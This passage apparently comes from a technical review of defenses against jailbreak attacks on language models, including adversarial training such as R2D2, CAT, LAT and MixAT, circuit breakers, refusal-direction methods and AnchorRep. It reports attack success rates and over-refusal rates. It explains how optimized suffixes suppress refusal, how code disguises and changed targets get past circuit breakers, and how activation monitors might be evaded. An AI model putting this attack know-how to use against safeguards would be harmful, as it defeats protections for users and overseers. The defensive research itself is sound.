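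3. Compute two safety losses on the updated test cases and an ordinary instruction-following loss on harmless conversations.
4. Update the weights to reduce the sum of the three.

Every 50 updates, the program resets 20% of the pool to keep the attacks varied. Even a test case that is never reset gets only about 110 GCG steps over the run.

With $t$ for the target opening and $y^+$ for a fixed refusal, the two safety losses are

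$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{away}} = -\log\big(1 - p_\theta(t \mid x, s)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{toward}} = -\log p_\theta(y^+ \mid x, s).$$

The away loss lowers the probability that GCG raises. If a suffix gives the agreeing opening a probability of 0.9, the away loss is 2.3, and if training cuts that probability to 0.01, the loss falls to 0.01. Cutting the probability further barely reduces the loss, even though a cut to 1 in 100,000 would make the attack much harder. The attack steps compensate by pushing the probability back up before each update. The toward loss trains the model to write something else, and the instruction loss keeps it from refusing everything.

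### What R2D2 resists

Mazeika and colleagues report that GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests against R2D2 and 31.8% against Llama 2 7B Chat (their full table has 5.5% and 32.5%). GCG's search could not reach a low loss on R2D2, so the attack usually failed at the first step, getting the model to agree. The table gives success rates on all 400 text requests. TAP is similar to PAIR but explores several lines of rewriting at once.

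| Attack | Zephyr 7B (%) | R2D2 (%) | Llama 2 Chat 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8 | 14.2 | 0.8 |
| GCG | 69.5 | 5.5 | 32.5 |
| AutoPrompt | 60.5 | 5.5 | 15.3 |
| AutoDAN | 75.0 | 17.0 | 0.5 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | 66.0 | 13.6 | 0.8 |
| PAIR | 58.8 | 48.0 | 9.3 |
| TAP | 66.5 | 60.8 | 9.3 |

R2D2 resists GCG far better than Llama 2 Chat does, but it resists PAIR far worse. Its training barely lowered the success rate of TAP, which was 61% on R2D2 and 67% on Zephyr. Llama 2 Chat and R2D2 evidently acquired different kinds of resistance, and only Llama 2 Chat's also works against readable attacks.

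The first two rows show that R2D2 complied less often when GCG had optimized a suffix (5.5% of requests) than when there was no attack (14.2%). On requests with background text, the rates were 21% and 48%. The most likely explanation is that R2D2 learned to treat garbled text after a request as a reason to refuse. That works against GCG, but it makes the low GCG rate a poor measure of how well the model recognizes a harmful request.

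Adversarial training also reduced R2D2's performance in ordinary use more than it first seemed. R2D2 scored 6.0 on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation and general knowledge. Mazeika and colleagues compared this with 6.5 for Mistral 7B Instruct, a chat model with the same base. Zephyr is a closer match, and Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues measured 7.3 for Zephyr and 5.7 for R2D2 in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024).

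They also wrote 40 harmless requests in the same blunt style as HarmBench's harmful ones. R2D2 answered only 42.5% of them. It refused when told to tell a story, but complied when asked politely whether it could tell one. The training requests were mostly commands, so the model seems to have learned to refuse commands as well as harmful content. Standard knowledge tests miss this because they usually leave out the chat template, and R2D2 refuses much less without it.

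### Whether Zephyr is a clean control

R2D2 and Zephyr share a base model, much of their code and a set of harmless conversations, but their training differs in more than the use of attacks. Zephyr's developers used SFT and then DPO to make it more helpful, and never trained it to avoid harm. R2D2 learned from refusals to harmful requests, and its published procedure has no DPO stage. The difference in robustness between the two models therefore combines the effects of learning to refuse at all, learning to refuse under attacks generated during training, and skipping a stage that rewarded helpfulness.

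Without an attack, R2D2 complied with 14.2% of requests and Zephyr with about 66%, so the first effect is large. A clean control would be a model trained with R2D2's losses, requests and number of updates but without the suffixes. Mazeika and colleagues did not train one, but Xhonneux and colleagues later did for a kind of adversarial training that takes less compute.

### Attacking embeddings instead of tokens

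A language model converts each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that the later layers process. An attack that can change the embeddings directly can move them slightly in whichever direction helps, instead of testing hundreds of token swaps as GCG does.

Xhonneux and colleagues call this continuous adversarial training (CAT). Let $E(x)$ be the embeddings of the request and $h$ a harmful response. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) writes the attack as

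$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon \text{ for all } i} \; \log p_\theta\big(h \mid E(x) + \delta\big),$$

where $\delta_i$ is the change to the $i$-th token's embedding and $\epsilon$ limits its size. The attack takes ten gradient steps. Training then raises the probability of a refusal and lowers that of $h$ with the change in place, and a third loss on harmless data preserves the model's usefulness. A second version, CAPO, replaces these losses with one similar to DPO's and needs no harmless data.

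Ten gradient steps take 20 passes through the model, counting forward and backward passes separately, while R2D2's five GCG steps take 2,570. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate a 299-fold reduction in computation compared with R2D2 over the whole training run. They based R2D2's figure on its published code, with 32 test cases per update and 2,000 updates. With the settings printed in the HarmBench paper, the reduction would be closer to 20-fold. *MixAT* estimates that renting the computing time costs $192 for R2D2 and $20 for CAT, so the practical saving is about tenfold.

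This training may not help against GCG, which leaves the request alone and adds a suffix of new tokens. CAT instead shifts the embeddings of the request's own tokens to points that match no real text, so neither set of attacks contains the other. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore tested the trained models with GCG and PAIR on 40 HarmBench requests. Each cell gives the rate before and after training, and the last column covers the 40 blunt but harmless requests.

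| Model and method | GCG success (%) | PAIR success (%) | Harmless requests answered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, CAT | 70 → 5 | 27.5 → 15 | 100 → 100 |
| Gemma 2B, CAPO | 70 → 17.5 | 27.5 → 12.5 | 100 → 100 |
| Phi-3 Mini, CAT | 25 → 5 | 40 → 40 | 97.5 → 65 |
| Phi-3 Mini, CAPO | 25 → 0 | 40 → 0 | 97.5 → 90 |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 87.5 → 17.5 | 90 → 77.5 | 100 → 100 |
| Zephyr 7B, CAT | 75 → 5 | 87.5 → 10 | 100 → 99 |
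| Llama 2 Chat 7B, CAT | 42.5 → 5 | 0 → 0 | 97.5 → 95 |

The robustness gains carry over to GCG on every model, including Llama 2 Chat, which was already resistant. The test used only 40 requests, so a 5% attack success rate means two successes, and the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 17%. Even so, the drops in success rate are far too large to be chance. Results against PAIR are mixed, and CAT had no effect on Phi-3 under that attack.

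As a control, Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma and Phi-3 with the loss behind CAPO but without the embedding attacks. GCG's success rate fell by 2.5 points on Gemma and rose by 2.5 on Phi-3, a change of one request in each case. When training included the attacks, the rate fell by 52.5 points on Gemma and 25 on Phi-3. This comparison is about as close to a clean ablation as the GCG literature offers, and it shows that training under attack caused nearly all of the resistance in these two models.

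Two further checks bear on why adversarial training works. When the researchers removed the limit $\epsilon$, the embedding attack reached its target on every model, so the training had not simply made the gradients useless to an attacker. A strong enough attack could still produce harmful responses. The loss under embedding attack also had a correlation of 0.99 with the loss under GCG, but the reported p-value implies that this figure is based on only four models.

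### Attacking hidden activations

In latent adversarial training (LAT), the attack changes the model's hidden activations, the intermediate results that each layer passes to the next, rather than its input. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) reasoned that these activations represent more abstract concepts than the input does, so training against changes to them might reach the source of a harmful behavior more directly.

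Split the model into $f_\theta$, which turns the prompt into activations, and $g_\theta$, which turns the activations into a response. The attacker and the trainer then solve

$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x) + \delta),\, h\big), \qquad \min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x) + \delta^*),\, y^+\big)\big].$$

The attacker makes the harmful response $h$ more likely, and the trainer restores the refusal $y^+$. In earlier versions of LAT, the attacker only pushed the model away from its correct response, not toward a specific harmful one. Sheshadri and colleagues attacked four layers spread through the network, changing activations only at the prompt positions, and combined this with attacks on the embeddings.

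The comparison on the chat version of Llama 3 8B includes a control model trained on refusals and harmful responses without any attack. The figures for the two trained models are averages over three training runs.

| Training | GCG (%) | PAIR (%) | Prefilling (%) | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7 | 8.9 | 48.8 | 0 |
| Refusal training, no attack | 3.9 | 14.3 | 13.5 | 1 |
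| With embedding and latent attacks | 0.9 | 3.3 | 6.8 | 9 |

On the same scale, R2D2 took 6,558 units of computation when the researchers applied it to Llama 2 Chat.

Here plain refusal training accounted for most of the added resistance to GCG, which seems to contradict the control by Xhonneux and colleagues. But the two controls used different losses, data, models and judges, and Llama 3 had already been through extensive safety training, which the extra refusal training may have reinforced. Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that, in some cases, most of the responses their judge marked as successful attacks were false positives, so the remaining success rates of 3.9% and 0.9% may overstate the danger. Adding attacks to the training helped in both studies, but their results differ on how much resistance a model can gain without them, which probably depends on its earlier training.

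### Combining kinds of attack

Each method so far is strongest against attacks like those it trained on. *MixAT* tests this pattern more systematically. It has another language model write persuasive paraphrases of a harmful request, then perturbs the embeddings of the paraphrases. In half of the batches, it perturbs the plain request instead. A version that needs more compute also adds suffixes from a 100-step GCG search to 10% of the training mixture.

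The table reports results from 500 steps of GCG on 40 requests and from XSTest, which measures over-refusal using harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Each cell gives GCG's success rate first and the share of XSTest requests answered second.

| Training | Zephyr 7B (%) | Llama 3 8B (%) | Qwen2.5 14B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0 / 98.8 | 47.5 / 98.0 | 70.0 / 99.2 |
| Paraphrases only | 55.0 / 94.0 | 52.5 / 84.4 | 67.5 / 71.6 |
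| Embeddings (CAT) | 12.5 / 50.0 | 7.5 / 48.4 | 5.0 / 52.4 |
| Hidden activations (LAT) | 45.0 / 93.2 | 17.5 / 84.4 | 27.5 / 78.8 |
| MixAT | 12.5 / 74.0 | 22.5 / 40.0 | 5.0 / 40.4 |
| MixAT with GCG suffixes | 2.5 / 56.4 | 2.5 / 47.6 | 2.5 / 46.8 |
| R2D2 | 0.0 / 33.6 | – | – |

Training on readable paraphrases alone gave little or no protection against GCG on Llama 3 and Qwen. On a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, GCG's success rate rose from 70% to 80%. CAT cut GCG's success rate on Llama 3 to 7.5%, but PAIR still succeeded on 70% of requests, slightly more than before training. MixAT lowered PAIR's rate to 2.5% but did worse than CAT against GCG. Only the version of MixAT with GCG suffixes did well against both attacks, and it took about eight times as long to train.

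Every model in the table with a GCG rate below 10% answered less than 60% of the harmless requests, so some of the resistance may come from a general readiness to refuse. It can't all come from that, because on Llama 3 the ordinary version of MixAT refused more harmless requests than the version with GCG suffixes but resisted GCG less. The chat model that Sheshadri and colleagues released achieved a better balance, with GCG failing on all 40 requests and the model answering 64% of XSTest. However, the MixAT researchers could not reproduce that model from the published code. The LAT row in the table shows their attempt.

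*MixAT* also tests how the strength of the trained changes affects the model. Training stores these changes in a small add-on to the weights, which the researchers multiplied by factors from 0 to 1.5. As the factor rose, attack success fell steadily and usefulness declined, with over-refusal increasing sharply above 1. Factors between 0.5 and 1 kept most of the protection with little loss of usefulness. A developer could therefore choose the factor after training.

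Success rates for attacks in ordinary language are only rough measures, because they can vary widely between papers. PAIR's success rate against R2D2 is 48% in HarmBench, 60% in the table by Xhonneux and colleagues, and 7.5% in *MixAT*. GCG's rate against the same model is close to zero in all three.

### Which layer to perturb

In the comparison above, training against attacks on the embeddings protected models better against GCG than training against attacks on hidden activations. This may just be because the LAT models were trained more mildly, since they also refused fewer harmless requests. *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training* (Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues, 2024) proposes a general rule for choosing which layer to perturb. Altinisik and colleagues measure each layer's intrinsic dimension, the number of variables needed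 to describe the activations that real inputs produce there. If that number is small compared with the size of the layer, a perturbation will probably land outside the region that real inputs occupy. They argue that training on such perturbations is what makes a model robust.

In encoder models, which classify text or retrieve documents, the lowest value was in the last layer. An attack there runs through only a small part of the network, and training took a quarter to a third of the usual computing time. In models that generate text, including Llama 2, Vicuna and Mistral, the lowest value was in the first layer, so the method reduces to ordinary adversarial training at the input.

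The study's robustness results all concern encoder models. One of these models is a safety filter that recognized 97% to 100% of harmful prompts produced by GCG. Such a filter can protect a deployed chatbot, but it doesn't make the chatbot itself harder to break. The measurements are compatible with embedding attacks having an advantage in generators, but Altinisik and colleagues did not test a generator's resistance to GCG.

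### Consistency training

In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) train a model on attacks that do not adapt to it during training. They start with harmful requests that the model refuses when they are stated plainly but answers when they are wrapped in a jailbreak. They then train the model to respond to the wrapped request as it did to the plain one. They don't need to write new refusals, because the model's own response is the target.

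They tried two versions. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) is supervised fine-tuning on the response to the plain request. Activation consistency training (ACT) matches internal activations instead, by minimizing the average over layers $l$ and positions $i$ of

$$\big\| a_{\theta,i,l}(\text{wrapped}) - a_{\theta_0,i,l}(\text{plain}) \big\|^2,$$

where $a$ is the activation and $\theta_0$ the weights before training. ACT covers only the tokens at the end that both prompts share, because matching all positions made training unstable.

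The training wrappers included role play, added prefixes and suffixes, and long lists of harmless requests that hide a harmful one. The researchers generated 830 to 1,330 examples per model, all before training began. They tested the models on two other sets of jailbreaks, which mixed familiar kinds with new ones. On one set, BCT cut the success rate on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. Averaged over both sets, jailbreaks succeeded 5.7% of the time after BCT and 38.1% after ACT. The BCT model answered 76% of harmless requests that look harmful, and the ACT model answered 88%.

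Irpan and colleagues don't report any tests with suffixes optimized against the trained models, so their results don't show resistance to GCG. Wolf and colleagues found that matching output probabilities across tokenizations made two of their three models easier to break with optimized suffixes, so a model can learn to ignore one kind of change to the prompt and become more sensitive to another.

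### Attacks outside the training set

Training on adversarial suffixes seems to protect models against some longer suffixes too. According to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), earlier theory and experiments found that the suffix length a model can withstand grows with the square of the length used in training. If so, doubling the training length would quadruple the length the model can withstand.

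Testing R2D2 with GCG favors the defense, because R2D2's away loss suppresses the kind of opening that GCG then tries to produce. An adaptive attacker would choose a different target, which would be a harder test. Xhonneux and colleagues ran an attack that its inventors call adaptive, and its success rate on Phi-3 fell from 100% to zero after either form of their training. But they used the inventors' published commands unchanged, so the attack had been adapted to other models and not to this defense. Given the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues on 12 other defenses, a near-zero success rate from an unchanged attack is weak evidence that no suffix works.

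## Circuit breakers and other defenses in internal representations

Latent adversarial training changes a model's activations in whichever way does the most damage, regardless of what they represent. Other defenses are built around activation patterns that accompany refusals or harmful text. The best-known of these, circuit breakers, cut GCG's success rate on Llama 3 8B from 44.5% to 2.5% in their developers' tests. Later tests confirmed much of this resistance to GCG but also found that some stronger attacks succeed and some harmless requests get garbled answers.

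### The refusal direction

A token's activation at a given layer is a long list of numbers, which defines a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction in this space that separates the requests a model refuses from those it answers. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations at the template tokens just before the reply. They then subtracted one average from the other:

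$$r = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmful}}} a(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmless}}} a(x),$$

where $a(x)$ is the activation for instruction $x$. As an invented example with two dimensions, suppose harmful instructions average $(4,1)$ and harmless ones $(1,1)$. The difference is $(3,0)$, so only the first number tells the two groups apart.

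Each layer and token position gives its own candidate direction. The researchers kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of instructions while changing little else. They found such a direction in all 13 open chat models they tested, which had 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. When they strengthened it in Gemma 7B, the model refused to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

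The 13 models include Llama 2 Chat and Qwen, and GCG breaks Qwen far more often than Llama 2 Chat. Having a refusal direction therefore doesn't explain why one model resists better than another. Models might differ in how easily a suffix can suppress that direction.

Arditi and colleagues tested whether an adversarial suffix suppresses the refusal direction, using the 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen and a single suffix that worked on many requests. They ran the model on 128 harmful instructions unchanged, with the adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. The activations pointed strongly along the refusal direction for the unchanged instructions and for those with the random suffix. With the adversarial suffix, they looked much like the activations for harmless instructions. The parts of the model that contributed most to the refusal direction also shifted their attention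 from the request to the suffix, which fits the hijacking that Ben-Tov and colleagues later measured.

Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that one model and one suffix are thin evidence. They also don't know what the direction represents, and it might be harm or danger more than refusal. Earlier work they cite found that suffixes hardly changed a related measure of harmfulness. A model under attack may therefore still represent a request as harmful without refusing it.

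Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, extended the test to three larger models and four attacks: GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN and a set of human-written jailbreaks. In all but the earliest layers, successful attacks moved the activations roughly opposite to the refusal direction. Resetting the strength of that direction to its usual value for harmful requests mostly stopped the attacks from working.

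The reset is weaker evidence than the measured shift. Strengthening the refusal direction makes models refuse even harmless requests, so the reset might also have stopped an attack that worked in some other way. The measured shift shows what the attacks did without any intervention by the researchers.

### A defense aimed at the harmful answer

Refusal training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, but the model can still write the harmful answers, so an attack only has to stop it from refusing. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) instead try to stop the model from producing the answer. They reason that countless prompts can lead to a harmful answer, but the model must pass through similar internal states to write it. A defense that disrupts those states needs examples of harmful answers but not of attacks.

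Against ordinary refusal training, a GCG suffix that gets the model to agree usually succeeds. With circuit breakers, the same suffix could produce the agreeing opening and still fail, because the model breaks down once it reaches the harmful content. Recovery training also acts after the opening, but it teaches the model to write a refusal there, while circuit breakers don't specify what the model should write instead.

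The training uses two sets of text, a harmful set and a retained set. The harmful set contains harmful requests and answers, which Zou and colleagues generated with a language model that had no safety training. They removed examples that closely resembled HarmBench's requests. The retained set contains ordinary conversations and harmless requests that look harmful.

Llama 3 needed two adjustments because it already refuses most harmful requests. If the model sees a harmful request first, its activations may reflect refusal more than the writing of a harmful answer. The harmful set therefore also included harmful answers without their requests. The retained set included refusals so that the training would not damage the model's existing ability to refuse.

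### The losses and their changing weights

Training starts from a finished chat model and keeps a frozen copy of it for comparison. Let $a_{\theta_0}(x)$ be an activation in the frozen copy and $a_\theta(x)$ the matching activation in the model being trained. For text $x_h$ from the harmful set, the rerouting loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}} = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{a_\theta(x_h)\cdot a_{\theta_0}(x_h)}{\|a_\theta(x_h)\|\,\|a_{\theta_0}(x_h)\|}\right).$$

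The fraction is the cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors point the same way. The table shows the loss for several possible new activations when the original activation is $(3,4)$.

| New activation | Cosine similarity | Rerouting loss |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 1 | 1 |
| (6, 8) | 1 | 1 |
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 |
| (−3, −4) | −1 | 0 |

The loss depends only on the new activation's direction, so making the activation longer doesn't lower it. The loss reaches zero when the new activation is at a right angle to the old one, and it stays at zero if the activation turns further.

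For text $x_r$ from the retained set, a second loss penalizes any change:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \| a_\theta(x_r) - a_{\theta_0}(x_r) \|.$$

At step $t$ of $T$, the total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha\left(1-\frac{t}{2T}\right)\mathcal{L}_{\text{reroute}} + \alpha\,\frac{t}{2T}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}.$$

For Llama 3, $\alpha$ was 10 and training lasted 150 steps. The weight on the rerouting loss fell from nearly 10 to 5, while the weight on the retain loss rose from near zero to 5. Training therefore disrupted the harmful activations first and increasingly protected ordinary behavior. Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss at layers 10 and 20, and the whole procedure took about 20 minutes on one data-center GPU.

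### Success rates and capability

The table gives attack success rates on HarmBench requests for two chat models before and after the training. The last two attacks change the model's embeddings or activations directly, which requires full control of the model.

| Attack | Mistral 7B (%) | With circuit breakers (%) | Llama 3 8B (%) | With circuit breakers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
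| Human-written jailbreaks | 77.4 | 6.8 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| AutoDAN | 93.4 | 0.0 | 3.7 | 0.0 |
| TAP, transferred | 85.8 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 2.1 |
| PAIR | 69.5 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| GCG | 88.7 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| Translated requests | 34.1 | 7.3 | 19.3 | 3.5 |
| Prefilling | 95.0 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
| Embedding attack | 92.1 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| Activation attack | 73.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 |

The training set for circuit breakers contained no GCG suffixes, yet GCG's success rate fell by more than 75 percentage points on Mistral and 42 on Llama 3. R2D2, which trained on GCG suffixes, did slightly better against GCG in the same tests (a 7.8% success rate), but PAIR succeeded on 59.9% of requests against it. Circuit breakers improved robustness across attacks, as one would expect from a defense that acts on the answer whatever the prompt.

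Results from a model that also reads images give further support. Zou and colleagues added harmful examples with images to its training set, but no optimized images. An attack that optimized the pixels of an image succeeded 91.0% of the time before the training and 14.3% after it.

Circuit breakers reportedly had little effect on the models' ordinary performance. On MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of ten, Mistral fell from 7.60 to 7.53 and Llama 3 from 8.05 to 8.00. The average over six tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed at 65.4 for Mistral and fell from 68.8 to 68.3 for Llama 3. Mistral refused 3.4% of 500 harmless requests from real users, up from 2.0%, and Llama 3 refused 6.2%, up from 2.2%. R2D2 refused 10.6%.

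Zou and colleagues also released results for Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 on which GCG failed completely. Cygnet combines circuit breakers with other methods, so its results can't show how much circuit breakers contributed.

### Which parts of the method matter

The ablations measured the average success rate of six attacks, including GCG, which was tested only as a transfer attack. On Llama 3, adding the harmful answers without requests lowered the average from 5.8% to 2.5%. Removing refusals from the retained set lowered it to 0.6%, but also lowered the MT-Bench score from 8.0 to 7.7.

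The researchers then tried pushing harmful activations toward random directions, which is how an older method makes models forget dangerous knowledge. On Llama 3, only one random version trained successfully, and its average attack success rate was 9.7%. On Mistral, the older method had a lower attack success rate than the rerouting loss (2.8% against 7.0%) but also a lower MT-Bench score (7.1 against 7.5). The exact form of the loss thus matters less on Mistral, where the choice is mainly between safety and usefulness.

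The defense also depends on which harms its training data covers. When Zou and colleagues trained Llama 3 on one category of harm at a time, it was best at resisting requests from that category. Training on a broad category, such as illegal activities, protected against other harms better than training on a narrow one, such as cybercrime. The training data therefore needs to include varied harmful answers, though not examples of attacks.

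Circuit breakers blocked GCG more often than a simple monitor did, which suggests how much the retraining itself adds. The researchers trained a small classifier to recognize harmful content from the original model's activations and stopped the response if any token triggered it. They set its sensitivity so that it wrongly stopped about as many harmless responses as circuit breakers did. With the monitor, GCG's success rate fell to 14.6% on Mistral and 9.1% on Llama 3, compared with 11.2% and 2.5% with circuit breakers.

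A classifier can therefore still detect most harmful answers from an ordinary model's activations, even when a GCG suffix bypasses the refusal. But these attacks were not designed to evade the classifier, and an attacker who knew about it might find suffixes that evade it too.

### Stronger attacks and independent tests

The defense's broadest claim is that harmful answers become hard to produce by any route. *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn and Geisler, 2024) tested this claim with a stronger version of the embedding attack, and the defense failed completely. The model can therefore still write harmful answers, and the original embedding test found low rates because its attack was weak. A string of real tokens might not work, though, because the embedding attack requires control of the model's internal inputs.

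*Breaking Circuit Breakers*, an independent check of the released model, found it moderately vulnerable to attacks with different target openings. A commenter on the post wrote that Llama 2 and Phi-3 were the hardest open models to break that they had seen, but were still easy to break by changing the target. The commenter also thought circuit breakers generalized better than most defenses. These remarks are informal and have no published success rates behind them, but they suggest that part of Llama 2 Chat's measured resistance is also specific to the usual target.

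*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the GCG test on four models. Circuit breakers stopped GCG on every request for Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma, but only reduced its success rate on Llama 2 Chat from 34% to 24%. The paper doesn't explain the exception. Since Llama 2 Chat refuses strongly, the harmful activations may have been hard to elicit during circuit-breaker training, as they were for Llama 3.

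Readable prompts that disguised requests as programming tasks, without an optimized suffix, succeeded 46% of the time on the defended Llama 3 and 42% on the defended Llama 2. These rates suggest that the disguise can keep circuit breakers from disrupting a harmful answer. An answer written inside code may produce activations too different from those in the harmful set to trigger the defense.

### Garbled answers and an inflated score

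When a circuit breaker takes effect, the model usually starts producing meaningless text. Zou and colleagues describe models that begin to comply before this happens. A judge correctly counts such a response as harmless, but when a harmless request triggers the circuit breaker, the user gets a useless answer, and tests that look only for refusal phrases don't detect the failure.

Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues (2026), in *AnchorRep*, retrained circuit breakers from the official recipe and measured how often the models gave garbled answers to harmless requests. The rate was 77% for Llama 3 and 22% for Mistral, but the Mistral figure is uncertain because another part of the paper gives 83%. The rates would be lower in ordinary use because the test requests resembled harmful ones.

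This may explain two results that seem to conflict. *Breaking Circuit Breakers* found that refusals of harmless requests rose from 4% to 38.5% on a similar test, while Wertheizer and colleagues found that refusals on Llama 3 fell by 48.6 percentage points. If one test counts garbled text as a refusal and the other doesn't, the same behavior will raise one number and lower the other. The tests also used different requests and different copies of the defended model, so this is only a possible explanation.

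When Wertheizer and colleagues tested the released Llama 3 checkpoint on MT-Bench, it scored 7.20, compared with 6.44 for the undefended model. This is unusual because safety training rarely makes a model more helpful. But their retrained copy scored about 0.2 points below the undefended model.

The extra points came from a fault in how the released checkpoint ends its turns. In 75% of responses, it carried on past its answer and invented further turns of conversation, often praising what it had just written. On one programming question, both models gave the same code, but the judge, which was Llama 3 itself, scored the released checkpoint's longer response 9 out of 10 and the original model's response 5.

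The 2024 paper reported a small loss, and the gain appears only in this later scoring. The fault matters mainly for studies that used the released checkpoint to measure how much the defense reduces performance.

Xie and colleagues report a much larger decline for Llama 3, whose score on school mathematics fell from 75.4% to 42.8% with circuit breakers. But their figures for Llama 3 on this test and on a general knowledge test are identical to those for Mistral, to two decimal places. The match is probably a copying error. Zou and colleagues found almost no change in Llama 3's mathematics score.

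### AnchorRep and transferred suffixes

Wertheizer and colleagues propose AnchorRep, a defense against transfer attacks. They suspected that a suffix works on several models because those models organize harmful prompts in similar ways. AnchorRep therefore trains a model to organize them differently from a second, frozen model called the anchor. Other losses push harmful prompts toward refusal and keep the responses to harmless prompts unchanged. Training takes 15 to 30 minutes and uses only 30 harmful prompts.

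The table compares it with circuit breakers and three other defenses that retrain internal representations. Each cell gives Llama 3 8B first and Mistral 7B second. The transferred suffixes come from 19 other models.

| Defense | Direct GCG (%) | Transferred GCG (%) | Garbled harmless answers (%) | Change in over-refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 0 / 2 | 0 / 1.0 | 77.1 / 22.1 | −48.6 / −2.4 |
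| RMU | 4 / 73 | 1.0 / 33.9 | 0.1 / 0.4 | +0.1 / +0.2 |
| RepBend | 4 / 3 | 1.0 / 1.9 | 0.1 / 10.0 | +9.2 / +9.9 |
| CRL | 0 / 5 | 0.1 / 1.8 | 28.4 / 33.6 | −1.1 / +17.6 |
| AnchorRep | 1 / 1–2 | 1.1 / 1.0 | 0 / 0 | −7.7 / +4.1 |

AnchorRep gives the best balance here, and its results on Mistral are more informative than those on Llama 3. Transferred suffixes had succeeded 36% of the time on the undefended Mistral, and AnchorRep lowered the success rate of direct GCG by 36 percentage points. On Llama 3, it made no difference to direct GCG, apparently because this version of the attack hardly worked on the undefended model, although other studies found GCG success rates of 20% to 45% on the same model.

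The evidence for the proposed mechanism is mixed. Within a model family, suffixes transferred more often between models with similar representations (rank correlation 0.91). Across families, the correlation was negative (−0.34), although the defense is meant for that case.

An ablation on Mistral gives another reason for doubt. Without the loss that pushes the model away from the anchor, both direct and transferred GCG still failed on every request, but over-refusal rose by 32 points, compared with 4 for the full method. The other losses were therefore enough to stop these attacks, and the push away from the anchor mainly limited the rise in refusals of harmless requests. Wertheizer and colleagues nevertheless call that push the core of the defense.

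AnchorRep also changes how attacks fail. The defended models often responded to attacks with fluent answers that had no usable content, such as a description of a fictional mind-reading machine. The researchers checked apparent successes by hand and didn't count such answers, so the low success rates depend partly on human judgments about which answers could do harm.

Wertheizer and colleagues ran standard attacks directly on the defended model, with no changes to get around AnchorRep, though they call these attacks adaptive. Even so, embedding attacks succeeded 40% to 88% of the time on the two largest models. TAP, which rewrites requests in ordinary language, succeeded 42% of the time on Llama 3, down from 50%.

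### Training while refusal is suppressed

If attacks work by suppressing the refusal direction, a model could be trained to refuse even while that direction is suppressed. Yu and colleagues did this with three chat models, removing the refusal direction from the activations for some of the harmful requests in training. They recalculated the direction every four steps because it changes as the model learns, and they removed it only during training, not in normal use.

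This is a form of adversarial training that doesn't have to search for an attack. It adds about half as many runs of the model as ordinary fine-tuning uses, and Yu and colleagues estimate that it needs 1,700 times less computation than R2D2. The table compares it with training on the same refusals without suppression, and with continuous adversarial training (CAT), which uses embedding attacks. Each cell gives GCG's success rate first and PAIR's second.

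| Training | Llama 3 8B (%) | Mistral 7B (%) | Gemma 7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1 / 29.9 | 63.5 / 69.7 | 61.4 / 38.4 |
| Refusals only | 28.3 / 29.1 | 57.5 / 43.4 | 54.7 / 29.5 |
| CAT | 11.8 / 16.1 | 19.9 / 45.7 | 14.9 / 14.8 |
| Refusals with the direction suppressed | 13.3 / 11.5 | 16.6 / 21.8 | 11.6 / 8.8 |

The second and last rows differ only in the suppression, so comparing them is close to a clean ablation. The suppression accounts for 15 to 43 points of the drop in GCG's success rate. With it, the models answered about as many harmless requests that look harmful as they did after ordinary refusal training.

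Many of the suffixes that still worked led Llama 3 to answer in another language or in slang. The refusal direction was calculated from plain English instructions, so it may not capture how the model recognizes harm in other kinds of text.

Xie and colleagues developed a related method called DeepRefusal. They calculate the direction once, before training, and then suppress it at randomly chosen layers and tokens during training. They also use recovery examples, in which the model must refuse after the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer. The next table shows results for Llama 3 at increasing suppression probabilities. The method samples layers and tokens separately, so a probability of 0.5 suppresses the direction at about a quarter of all possible layer and token combinations.

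| Probability of suppression | GCG (%) | Prefilling (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) |
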